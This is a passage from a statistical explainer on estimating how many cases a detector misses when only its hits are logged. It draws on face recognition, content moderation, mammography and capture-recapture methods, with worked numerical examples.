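In the example of the 500 patients, the estimate of 50 missed cancers is based on five cancers found in 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans. Cronin and Vickers recalculated the sensitivity as if those biopsies had found fewer.

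| Cancers found among the 40 | Implied misses among all 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 3 | 30 | 69% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Changing one patient's diagnosis out of 500 moves the estimated sensitivity by 6 to 13 percentage points, and differences of this size happen by chance. With 5 cancers in 40 biopsies, the 95% confidence interval for the cancer rate among normal scans runs from 4% to 27%, which puts the sensitivity between about 40% and 80%.

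Cronin and Vickers also simulated 5,000 patients, a tenth of them ill, who took a test with a continuous score. They measured the test by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.750. They then pretended that doctors had checked only about 500 of the patients, mostly those with high scores, and applied the correction. They did this five times on the same patients and got 0.690, 0.852, 0.550, 0.812 and 0.790, so the test could have looked anywhere from nearly useless to very good.

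The weights cause most of the swings. In the tenth of patients with the lowest scores, the chance of a check was 0.6%, so doctors checked about three people out of 500. If one of those three was ill, that patient counted as about 170 ill patients.

Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected values were right on average, at 0.758, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. A study of 100 patients with everyone checked would be about as imprecise. Checking more patients helped only if it turned up more misses. When Cronin and Vickers had 60% of the patients checked, almost none of them with low scores, the spread was about as wide as before.

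Published studies have had the same problem. One study of a self-administered test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The doctors had found no misses, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that one miss would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart study with 32 misses reported a sensitivity of 65%, which would have changed only to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

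Resampling the data to get a margin of error does not help the cervical study, because a sample with no misses produces only resamples with no misses, each of which gives 100%. Cronin and Vickers suggest planning ahead to give the definitive test to a random sample of patients with negative results. In medicine that means unnecessary procedures for healthy people, but checking a random sample can be much easier for a log of faces or messages.

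### A million non-hits

A hypothetical detector has 400 true hits and a million non-hits, 100 of which are misses. Its sensitivity is 400 out of 500, or 80%. The operator has kept all the non-hits, and someone checks a random sample of 10,000.

On average the checker will find one miss, which represents 100 misses and gives the correct sensitivity. But the chance of finding exactly one is only 37%. There is also a 37% chance of finding none, which makes the sensitivity look like 100%, and an 18% chance of finding two, which makes it look like 67%.

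Finding no misses in the sample still limits how common they could be. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 would contain three misses on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. So with 95% confidence, the rate is below 3 in 10,000. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* checks that find no misses. Among a million non-hits, that limit allows up to 300 misses, and so a sensitivity as low as 57%.

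Estimating the number of misses accurately takes far more work. To get within about a fifth, the checker would need to find around 25 misses, which would take about 250,000 checks.

Even a rough sample is much better than none, though. The London police log for 2024–25 was consistent with any miss rate from 0 to 99.93%. If the force had kept 10,000 random non-hits from that year, and a reliable check had found nobody from the watchlist among them, there would probably have been fewer than about 940 misses among the 3.1 million non-hits. With 2,067 correct alerts, that would put the miss rate at 31% or less.

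### Looking where misses are likely

Most misses probably score higher than most correct non-hits, since a wanted person in bad light still looks somewhat like their own photo. So it makes sense to check a larger share of the cases that scored just under the threshold, as long as the analyst knows the sampling rates and weights the results accordingly.

Suppose 20,000 of the million non-hits fall in a band just below the threshold, and the checker samples 5,000 from the band and 5,000 from the other 980,000. Each miss found in the band then represents 4 misses, and each one found elsewhere represents 196. How much this split improves the estimate depends on where the misses are. The true number of misses is 100, and the last column gives the typical error (the standard deviation) of the estimate.

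| Choice of the 10,000 checks | Location of the 100 misses | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all non-hits | anywhere | 100 |
| Half in the band, half elsewhere | 99 in the band, 1 elsewhere | 22 |
| Half in the band, half elsewhere | 80 in the band, 20 elsewhere | 64 |
| Half in the band, half elsewhere | none in the band, 100 elsewhere | 140 |

If the scores are good enough to put 99 of the misses in the band, the 10,000 checks estimate the total about as precisely as 170,000 random ones would. With 80 in the band, the checker nearly always estimates the band's count about right, but nine times out of ten finds none of the other 20 misses and arrives at a total of about 80 instead of 100. One time in ten, the checker finds one of the 20, which adds 196 to the estimate. If the misses are people whose watchlist photos are so poor that they score no higher than strangers, splitting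 the checks this way gives a less precise estimate than choosing all 10,000 at random.

Checking only the band would leave out every non-hit outside it, and any misses among those would be as invisible as in a hits-only log.

Pinterest has run a version of this design daily for more than a year to measure how much rule-breaking content its users see (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Most violating posts that people still see are ones that the company's enforcement has missed or not yet reached, so this measurement comes close to counting misses.

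Each day the system draws a sample of posts, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels for a typical policy. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models, plus a small constant. The constant keeps the chance above zero for posts that the safety models rate as harmless. A language model then labels whether each sampled post breaks the rules, and the system divides each post's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection. The risk score therefore affects which posts are checked but does not, on average, change the estimate.

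In three policy areas, sampling with the risk scores yielded 6, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, using the scores narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. But relying on them more heavily can widen it. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, so that the sample consisted almost entirely of high-risk posts, the margin became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Violating posts with low scores then turned up very rarely but carried a very large weight when they did, like illness among the lowest-scoring patients in Cronin and Vickers' simulation.

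### Dividing checks between hits and non-hits

An operator with a fixed budget also has to decide how to divide its checks between hits and negatives. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied this choice for text labeled by a language model. The model classified 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not.

When the model labelled a job as remote, the advertisement's text supported the label about 95% of the time. The usual check, reading only the flagged advertisements, would therefore have found few errors. But the model had failed to flag 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote in a separate field. That figure somewhat overstates the model's failures, since about half of the advertisements it missed say nothing about where the work takes place. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than the ones it caught in comparable groups, because the model tended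 to overlook a single mention of remote work in a long advertisement, and better-paid jobs have longer advertisements. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small.

Farahat recommends starting with a pilot of 150 to 300 records that includes both flagged and unflagged ones from every part of the data. The pilot shows roughly where the errors are, and the remaining checks follow a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The rule assigns checks to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by how much the errors vary within it. For the million non-hits with 80 misses in the band, it would put only about 2,200 of the 10,000 checks in the band and 7,800 elsewhere, because the group outside the band is so large. The typical error would fall from 64 to 56.

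If the pilot finds no errors in a group, the estimated variation there is zero, so the rule assigns the group no further checks, even though a few clean records prove very little. Farahat avoids this by assuming that the error rate in such a group is at the upper limit from the rule of three. The largest group in the study had 28,500 advertisements that the model hadn't flagged and that contained no obvious keyword for remote work. After the pilot, the rate of remote jobs there could still have been as high as 3.3%, or about 940 jobs. Further checks brought the total read to 336 advertisements, none of them remote, which lowered the limit to 0.9%, or about 250 jobs.

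The person doing the checks shouldn't know what the system decided. Farahat's readers saw neither the model's label nor the salary, since the study was about salaries. In an early round, one reader had seen the salaries, and that reader's judgments of which jobs were remote followed pay about three times as steeply as in a later blind round. With 200 advertisements, this is only suggestive. Something similar could happen with faces if an officer reviewing a non-hit knows that the software has rejected it.

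### When the checker is wrong

When misses are rare, even a tiny error rate in the checking can ruin the estimate. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a platform where 0.1% of views go to violating content and the language model wrongly labels 0.1% of acceptable content as violating. Out of a million views, 1,000 are of violating content, and the model wrongly labels another 999 as violating. About half of the apparent violations are false, and the measured rate is almost double the true one.

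Missed violations matter much less. If the model misses a tenth of the violating posts, the measured rate drops by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false positives.

Suppose the system had missed nobody among the London faces, and a reviewer checking 10,000 random non-hits wrongly matched one in a thousand to someone on the watchlist. The reviewer would report ten misses. Each sampled face represents about 315 non-hits, so the force would conclude that it had missed 3,145 people. It would estimate a miss rate of 60% when the true rate was zero.

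If the checker's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes their effect. Call the checker's false positive rate *f* and its sensitivity *r*. Then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With *f* at 0.1% and *r* at 90%, the platform would measure 0.19%, and the formula would return the true rate of 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to *f*. If *f* were really 0.12% and the analyst still used 0.1%, the estimate would be 22% too high. Estimating *f* even to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 25,000 items known to be acceptable.

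Checking every apparent miss again is often easier. In the London example, that means a careful second look at ten faces, which could remove nearly all the false misses. It would not recover real misses that the first reviewer overlooked, but those matter less.

The reference labels may also be wrong. Farahat found that 86% of the jobs the model seemed to have wrongly labelled remote were remote according to their own text, but the employers had not ticked the box. Farahat's two readers agreed on only about 70% of advertisements at first, mostly because they had different ideas of what counts as remote. They needed a written rule for cases such as jobs with some days at home. Dobi and colleagues similarly report that their model's errors are usually on borderline posts.

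### Waiting for the truth

Some detectors' misses eventually become known without anyone checking the negatives. A tumour that a screening scan missed will usually grow, and the patient will go to a doctor. Cancer screening programmes therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used this method in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. The trial randomly assigned half of them to a group where radiologists used AI to read the scans, and the other half to a group where two radiologists read each scan without AI. Follow-up lasted two years for women with no further screening scheduled, and it avoided the need to biopsy tens of thousands of healthy women. There were 1.55 interval cancers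 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference.

Follow-up can go wrong in two directions. First, an interval cancer may not have been there on the day of the scan. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans taken before 46 interval cancers. They judged that 8 were clear misses, 19 showed nothing at all, and the other 19 had slight signs. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found visible signs in 37 of 119 Swiss cases.

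If the Swiss proportion held in the Swedish trial, and only the cancers with visible signs counted as misses, the sensitivity with AI would be about 93% instead of 80.5%. The lower figure is more useful to a woman deciding how far to trust a clear result, because it takes into account every cancer that appears before her next appointment. An engineer improving the software needs the higher one, which counts as misses only the cancers that the software could have seen.

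The second problem is that some missed tumours grow so slowly that they aren't discovered within two years, and these count as correct non-hits. This could favour the AI group in the Swedish trial. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while the number of interval cancers differed by only about 11. If some of the 80 extra cancers would have gone unnoticed for years, the group without AI had similar ones that nobody found or counted as misses. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain in sensitivity, because the gain held for invasive cancers, though not for those at the earliest stage.

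Medical researchers often use a strong check for the hits and a weaker one for the non-hits, and they call the resulting error differential verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a weak check fails to detect some misses, which are then counted as correct, so both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) look better than they are.

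De Groot and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors tested whether patients who could fully straighten an injured elbow had no fracture. Patients who couldn't straighten it were X-rayed. Most of those who could were followed up by phone after seven to ten days, but 181 had an X-ray, against the study's plan, which made it possible to apply the Begg and Greenes correction. Judged by X-ray alone, the share of patients with a normal elbow test who had no fracture was lower than the study had reported, and below the 97% the doctors wanted before relying on the test. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting the results separately for each kind of check.

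Outside medicine, complaints are the closest thing to follow-up, but they are even weaker evidence. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prevalence of violating content and the number of confirmed user reports. Many people don't report what they see, some because they were looking for it. Police could learn of a few misses if they arrested someone on the watchlist elsewhere and discovered that the person had recently walked past their cameras. But this would reveal misses only among the people they caught, who may differ from those they didn't.

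### Keeping faces in order to check them

A system that deletes non-hits in under a second leaves none to sample afterward, so it has to select a random sample while it is running, before it deletes them.

For face recognition, this means keeping pictures of people who did nothing to attract attention. A sample of 10,000 from London's year of scans would include about one in every 315 faces, which is far less intrusive than keeping them all. Checking more cases near the threshold would make people who slightly resemble someone on the watchlist more likely to have their pictures stored. In the design with a band of 20,000, one in four of them would, compared with one in 196 of everyone else.

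The weighted estimate uses only three counts from each group: the non-hits, the non-hits someone checked, and the checked non-hits that turned out to be misses. The force can therefore delete each picture once a reviewer has decided about it and keep only the tally. Nobody can correct the reviewer's mistakes after that, so it would be sensible to do the second look at apparent misses before deleting them.

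The force can also store less with each picture. A reviewer can't compare a passer-by with 18,000 watchlist photos, but the system has already found the most similar one. If the force keeps only that photo with the passer-by's face, and not the time or place, a reviewer can still judge whether the two show the same person. This would catch people who scored just under the threshold against their own photo, but not those who scored higher against someone else's, so the estimate of misses would still be somewhat too low. Researchers can avoid using strangers' faces by sending volunteers past the cameras, though volunteers may be easier to recognise than the people the police are looking for.

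Pinterest's data are less sensitive, since the labelling model receives posts but not the identities of the people who viewed them. The company still restricts access to the samples and limits how long it keeps them. It uses the labels only for measurement, not to decide which posts to remove.

A police force would find that last rule hard to follow. If a reviewer looking at last week's sample recognised a man wanted for a violent crime, officers would be under strong pressure to act. But acting would turn the sample into a second search of people the system had cleared, and the public would have good reason to object. The force would need to decide whether officers could act in such cases, and publish its decision, before it started keeping faces.

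## Estimating misses from the pattern of the hits

An operator who has deleted every non-hit, or lacks the resources to check any, can't sample them for misses but can still estimate the misses from the hits by assuming something about how the two are related. An analyst can extend the curve of the hits' scores below the threshold, count how often the same people or accounts turn up among the hits, or, if the inputs survive, train a model on the confirmed hits and use it to estimate how many similar cases went unlabelled. Each method gives a single figure only because of its assumption, since the log alone is consistent with almost any miss rate.

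### Extending the curve of scores

Suppose a police force keeps the score of every alert, and officers have confirmed which alerts were right. Suppose also that the scores of all the wanted people who pass the cameras, caught or not, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The threshold then divides the curve into true hits above it and misses below it. The analyst finds the curve whose upper part best matches the scores of the true hits, and uses the share of that curve below the threshold to estimate the share of wanted people the system missed.

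Here are two curves that a force using a threshold of 0.64 might consider.

| | Narrow curve | Wide curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all wanted people | 0.75 | 0.697 |
| Spread (standard deviation) of all their scores | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Average score of the hits | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Spread of the hits' scores | 0.081 | 0.095 |
| Share below 0.64 (miss rate) | 14% | 34% |

The calculation for the last row starts with the threshold minus the average, divided by the spread. For the narrow curve, (0.64 − 0.75) / 0.10 is −1.1, and 14% of any bell curve lies more than 1.1 standard deviations below its average. With 24 true hits, the narrow curve implies about 4 misses and the wide one about 12.

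The hits have the same average score under both curves, so we need their spread to distinguish the curves. Statisticians usually use the average and spread together, through maximum likelihood. They divide the height of the bell curve at each hit's score by the share of the curve above 0.64, multiply the results, and choose whichever average and spread for the curve make the product largest.

This method needs many hits. With only 24, chance typically shifts the measured spread by about 0.01, nearly as much as the 0.014 difference between the two curves. With 2,067, as in London's year, the typical error is about 0.001, and the curves are easy to distinguish. The analyst must also remove false alerts first, because strangers mostly score just above the threshold and leaving them in would make the curve seem to extend further down.

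The method fails if the scores don't follow a bell curve. Suppose 2,000 wanted people walk past. Half have good watchlist photos, and their scores follow the narrow curve. The other half have bad photos and score around 0.40, with a spread of 0.08. The system catches about 864 people with good photos and one with a bad photo. The hits fit the narrow curve almost perfectly, so the analyst reports a miss rate of 14%, but the true rate is 57%.

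### What theorems about cut-off samples guarantee

In 1897 Francis Galton studied the speeds of American trotting horses from a register that listed only those able to cover a mile in two and a half minutes or less. Nobody had recorded the slower horses or how many there were, and Galton assumed that all the times, including the missing ones, followed a bell curve. A detector's log is similarly incomplete. Even when the police count every face, they don't know how many of the faces below the threshold belonged to wanted people, so the wanted people's scores are truncated.

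Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*, proved that Galton's approach can work if the data are normal, the cut-off is known and at least some fixed share of cases, say 1%, gets past it. Under those conditions, a computer can estimate the whole curve to any desired accuracy in a reasonable time. The number of samples it needs grows with the desired accuracy at the same rate as if nothing were missing, but it needs more hits when the detector catches a smaller share of real cases.

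The London threshold is public, but other systems have a less clear rule for what reaches the log. Several filters may act in turn, a supplier may change a setting without telling anyone, or staff may dismiss some alerts before recording them. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that if the rule could be anything, even unlimited samples are not enough to recover the original distribution of scores. If a hidden rule lets through a tenth of cases, no method can be guaranteed to estimate the probability of every range of scores to within 45 percentage points. A rule that removes scores in many tiny gaps can make one bell curve look like another.

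Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019) later showed, in *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, that the normal curve can be recovered without knowing the rule if the rule is simple enough, such as one that keeps a single continuous range of scores. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024), in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, found fast methods for simple rules and extended the results to some other families of curves. The analyst still has to know which family the data belong to.

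*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) examines how to learn the rule itself from only the cases that satisfied it. In the worst case this is impossible for most kinds of rule, but it becomes possible with samples from a reference population that gives reasonable weight to every kind of case that can occur. A force that has kept only its hits would have to get those samples from another source.

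The most useful extension for detectors may be regression, which predicts a score from other facts about a case. A police force could predict face scores from the lighting and the age of the watchlist photo. Then the scores as a whole needn't follow a bell curve, as long as the differences between actual and predicted scores do. Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features*, gave the first fast method that works without knowing the cut-off, provided the cut-off keeps scores in a limited number of separate ranges. Daskalakis and colleagues had already proved that a fixed share of cases must get past the cut-off. Kouridakis and colleagues proved that those cases must also vary enough in every recorded feature. If only one person with a bad photo ever sets off an alert, the force can't learn how much a bad photo lowers the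 score.

### Counting repeats

Some logs show who or what set off each hit. A chatbot company that screens requests for attempted fraud can count how many times it has flagged each account. Suppose in one month it flagged 60 accounts once, 15 twice and 3 accounts three times. Since most of these accounts were flagged only once, there are probably many more fraudsters that the company hasn't flagged at all. If many accounts had been flagged repeatedly, it would probably have found nearly all the fraudsters.

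Biologists use this reasoning to count animals from repeated trapping. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, gives a simple formula. If *f*₁ is the number caught once and *f*₂ the number caught twice, then

number never caught ≥ *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂).

For the chatbot, that is 60² / (2 × 15), or at least 120 active accounts that the filter never flagged. The company has seen 78 of about 198 active accounts, or 39%.

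The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it occurs at random at a steady rate. If active accounts attract λ flags each on average, the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags are e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Squaring the chance of one flag and dividing by twice the chance of two gives exactly the chance of none. The log omits accounts with no flags, so statisticians call the distribution of its flag counts a zero-truncated Poisson distribution. Here λ is about 0.5, and the model predicts two or three accounts with three flags, which matches the log.

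The estimate covers accounts, not messages. If an account with one flag sent 50 fraudulent messages, the formula does not count the 49 that the filter missed.

The formula also gives only a minimum, because some accounts are easier to catch than others. Say there are 100 careless fraudsters who average one flag each and 1,000 careful ones who average 0.1. About 127 accounts will have one flag and 23 will have two, so the formula gives about 350 that the filter never flagged. The real number is about 940. The careless accounts produce most of the repeats, which makes the filter look more thorough than it is. *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (2009) traces this minimum to the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which guarantees that, apart from chance, the formula never overestimates the misses as long as each account's rate is steady.

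Chao tested the formula on populations of known size. In one experiment, researchers kept 135 wild rabbits in an enclosure and set traps for 18 nights. They caught 76 of them, 43 once and 16 twice, and the formula put the total at 134. Methods that assumed every rabbit was equally easy to catch gave about 96. Estimates for Edinburgh's 420 taxis were less consistent, averaging about 400 across 14 sets of sightings but ranging from 253 to 691. The highest came from a set with only five taxis seen twice, because the formula is very unstable when there are few repeats.

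Van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen (2003), in *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records*, applied the method to a police log of hits, the Dutch arrests for illegal possession of firearms in 1998 and 1999. In five regions, police had caught 2,561 people once, 72 twice and 5 three times. The simplest Poisson model gave an estimated total of about 44,000 people. When the researchers let the arrest rate depend on age, criminal record and other details, the estimate rose to about 63,000, of whom police had never caught about 60,000. The 95% confidence interval for the total ran from 44,000 to 81,000.

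The analyst estimates the total by weighting each arrested person by one over their chance of being arrested at least once, as with the biopsied patients. In a planned sample the analyst sets that chance, but here it has to be estimated from repeat arrests.

A similar analysis of drunk drivers gave an estimate of about 114,000. The counts varied more than the model allowed, even after accounting for the recorded details, so van der Heijden and colleagues treated the figure as a minimum. The negative binomial, a more flexible model, allows for hidden differences between people. But Cruyff and Van der Heijden (2014) point out in *Sensitivity analysis and calibration of population size estimates* that such data do not identify the model. They suggest fixing the amount of hidden variation at several values and seeing how much the estimate changes.

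Other problems push the estimate up instead of down. The Poisson model requires that one flag doesn't change the chance of another, but companies often ban accounts they catch. If the chatbot company had banned half of the accounts after their first flag, it would have seen about 69 accounts with one flag and 7 or 8 with two, and the formula would have given more than 300 hidden accounts instead of 120. If it had banned all of them, no account would have had a second flag, and the formula would divide by zero. Police cameras have the same problem, because a person arrested after an alert won't walk past again the next day.

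*Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture–recapture data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for an excess of cases seen exactly once and a correction for it. The model assumes that some share of the population has a count of one regardless of the usual process, so the correction depends on having the right model for everyone else. A company that records its own bans has better evidence about the cause of the excess.

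No version of the method can count accounts that the filter can't catch. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of a gun owner who has buried the gun at home and has no chance of arrest. The chatbot equivalent might be a user who writes in a language the filter can't read. Entering the same arrest twice by mistake also lowers the estimate, because it creates a false repeat.

### Learning from confirmed hits and everything else

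A log that keeps every input, such as all the messages sent to a chatbot, contains unchecked inputs as well as hits. Researchers call this kind of data positive and unlabelled. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the example of a bank that labels only confirmed fraud. The other transactions are a mixture of legitimate ones and undiscovered fraud.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to estimate the mixture by assuming that every real case has the same chance, *c*, of having a label, whatever it looks like. They call this assumption "selected completely at random".

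The analyst trains a model to predict from a case's content whether it has a label. Only real cases have labels, and a share *c* of them do, so

chance of a label = *c* × chance that the case is real.

If a case is certainly real, its chance of a label is *c*. The analyst can therefore set aside some labelled cases before training, average the model's predictions for them, and use that average as *c*. Dividing the number of labelled cases by *c* gives the number of real ones. Strictly, this works only if the content of the labelled cases leaves no doubt that they are real. Otherwise the estimate of *c* is too low.

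When the labels are a detector's true hits, *c* is the detector's sensitivity. With 600 true hits and a *c* of 0.6, there would be 1,000 real cases and 400 misses.

Elkan and Noto tested the method on 500 positive and 1,000 negative computer-generated points, with a random fifth of the positives labelled. It estimated *c* at 0.193, close to the true 0.2. They also tried it on protein records, using labelled cases from a specialised database. They expected about 10% of a random selection of other records to belong in the database, and manual checking found that 348 of 4,906, or 7%, did.

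A detector picks its hits because they look like real cases, whereas the curators of a database may pick proteins for reasons that have little to do with how recognisable the records are. Suppose a filter blocks abusive messages that contain any word on a fixed list. Of 1,000 abusive messages, 600 contain a listed word and 400 use code words. A model trained to predict which messages were blocked will learn the word list. It will give the blocked messages a chance of being blocked of nearly 1 and the others nearly 0, so the estimate of *c* will be close to 1. The analyst will conclude that the filter catches almost everything, when it catches 60%. More data will not correct this error, because it will only help the model learn the list better.

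Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labelled cases are often more obvious or easier to obtain. A weaker assumption lets the chance of a label depend on a case's recorded features. Each labelled case then counts as one divided by its own chance of a label, as in the earlier weighting methods. This requires knowing or estimating those chances, and *PUe* (2026) warns that the estimates can collapse to near 1 for labelled cases and near 0 for unlabelled ones, as happens with the word list. For a detector with a fixed threshold, those extreme values are correct. Real cases below the threshold had no chance of a label, so weighting the labelled cases cannot account for them.

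The model may still help reviewers choose which non-hits to check, since it can rank unlabelled messages by how much they resemble confirmed abuse. Reviewers would also need to sample some from the bottom of the ranking, because the code-word messages may well be there.

### Which assumptions the log can test

| Method | What the log must keep | Main assumption | Likely error if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
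| Extending the curve | Scores of true hits | Missed cases continue the curve of the hits | Either direction, with no limit |
| Counting repeats | An identity for each hit | Flags arrive at random and don't affect later ones | Too few misses if some accounts are harder to catch, too many if flags lead to bans |
| Positive and unlabelled cases | Every input | True hits are a random draw from real cases | Far too few misses when the detector chose the hits |

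Counting repeats needs the least data and has the most predictable errors. If the company leaves flagged accounts alone for the month, the result is a defensible minimum for the number of accounts the filter missed. If some accounts are easier to detect than others, the log contains some evidence of it, because the counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts. The log can't show whether people became more careful after a flag. Van der Heijden and colleagues read arrest reports and interviewed police officers to find out whether officers treated people differently after a first arrest. They concluded that any such effect was small, but they had no comparable information about the offenders.

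*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) gives a test for whether the labelled cases are a random draw from the real cases. The test ranks the unlabelled cases by how closely they resemble the labelled ones, then adds enough of the top-ranked cases to the labelled ones to reach the expected number of real cases. It assigns artificial labels at random within that group many times and checks whether the actual labels look unusual by comparison. But the test needs the prevalence to decide how many cases to add, and an operator who knew the prevalence could calculate the misses directly. An operator whose detector assigned the labels also already knows that they are not random.

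A log of hits can show whether the scores above the threshold look like part of a bell curve, but it has no evidence about the scores below. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, make this point about estimating a population from several overlapping lists, such as lists of people killed in the Kosovo war. Two models can fit the people on the lists equally well but give very different totals for those on none, so a better fit is no reason to prefer one total. The three argue that it is better to publish no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption from knowledge of the particular case.

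A force could test the curve just below the alert threshold by recording scores from 0.60 while still alerting officers only from 0.64. With 2,067 true hits, the narrow curve predicts about 165 wanted people in that band. If reviewers found 400, the curve would be wrong. Finding about 165 would support the curve, but there could still be wanted people with bad photos whom it doesn't account for. In the example with 1,000 good photos and 1,000 bad ones, the curve predicts 69 people in the band and the true figure is about 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

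## Comparing two detectors run on the same cases

A second detector can find some of the cases below the first one's threshold, while a curve fitted to the first detector's hits gives only a guess about them. If both detectors see the same cases and someone checks every hit from either, an analyst can calculate how much more sensitive one is than the other without assuming anything about the cases both missed. Estimating how many cases both missed, and therefore each detector's absolute sensitivity, requires an assumption about how much their misses overlap. AI systems often miss the same cases, and an analyst who ignores this will overestimate the sensitivity of both.

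### Which detector finds more

Suppose a police force uses detector B and is considering replacing it with detector A. It runs both on the same cameras with the same watchlist, and officers check everyone either one flags. The table covers only the real cases, the people on the watchlist who walked past the cameras.

| | B fired | B did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fired | 48 | 32 | 80 |
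| A did not fire | 12 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 60 | unknown | unknown |

If both detectors missed *x* wanted people, there were 92 + *x* real cases, so A's sensitivity is 80 / (92 + *x*) and B's is 60 / (92 + *x*). Dividing A's sensitivity by B's cancels 92 + *x* and leaves 80 / 60, or 1.33, so A finds a third more wanted people than B, whatever *x* is. A force can use the same cancellation to work out the effect of a stricter threshold from its own log.

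With so few cases, chance could account for some of the gap. If the two detectors were equally sensitive, A and B would be equally likely to have found each of the 44 people whom only one of them found, and a split as uneven as 32 to 12 would occur about four times in a thousand. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1.6.

*Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) sets out this result for medical tests and applies it to false positive rates too. When the more sensitive test also raises more false alarms, as is common, the paper compares the two tests by the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. If A raised 100 more false alerts than B and found 20 more wanted people, that ratio would be five. Like precision, the ratio depends on prevalence, so it would be about 50 in a place with a tenth as many wanted people.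 A force that knows how prevalence differs between the two places can convert one ratio into the other.

The ratio is enough for choosing between A and B, but it would be the same if the sensitivities were 80% and 60% or 8% and 6%. Because B found 12 people whom A missed, A's sensitivity can't be higher than 80 / 92, or 87%. B's can't be higher than 65%. A single log is always compatible with a miss rate of zero, but the two logs together rule that out for both detectors.

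Both detectors have to run live, since the non-hits soon disappear. If a force tested the new software, A, on the stored images of B's 60 true hits, A would recognise 48 of them, and the force might conclude that A was worse. The 32 people whom only A can find never entered B's log, so this test could never show that A was better. The drawback of a live trial is that officers have to stop people based on alerts from software that the force hasn't yet adopted. If they check only B's alerts, nobody will know how many of A's other hits were right.

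### Two separate groups

An operator who can't run both detectors on every case can split the cases at random and run one detector on each group. According to *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021), Schatzkin and colleagues showed that if the groups have the same size and prevalence, the ratio of the numbers of real cases found in each estimates the ratio of the detectors' sensitivities.

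The Swedish mammography trial had this design. Screening with AI found 1.3 times as many cancers as screening without it, but the ratio of the reported sensitivities was only 1.09, probably because two years of follow-up didn't reveal the slow-growing tumours that screening missed. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of slow-growing tumours, so the ratio of 1.3 accounts for them and is the better guide to what the software can detect. It doesn't show whether finding those tumours helps the women.

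The equal-prevalence condition can fail even in a randomised trial if people drop out. In the Dutch IMPROVE trial of cervical screening, some women took their own sample and others had a clinician take it, and more women withdrew from the clinician group. Van de Ven and colleagues note that the women who withdrew may have been at higher risk, since people who skip screening tend to be. An AI company would have a similar problem if it tried a new abuse filter on customers who volunteered for it.

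One remedy is to also give the other test to the people who tested positive and turned out to be ill. Suppose an operator runs detector A on half of the traffic and detector B on the other half, and A's half happens to contain half as many real cases as B's.

| | B's half | A's half |
|---|---|---|
| True hits | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, the other detector also catches | 48 (80%) | 24 (60%) |

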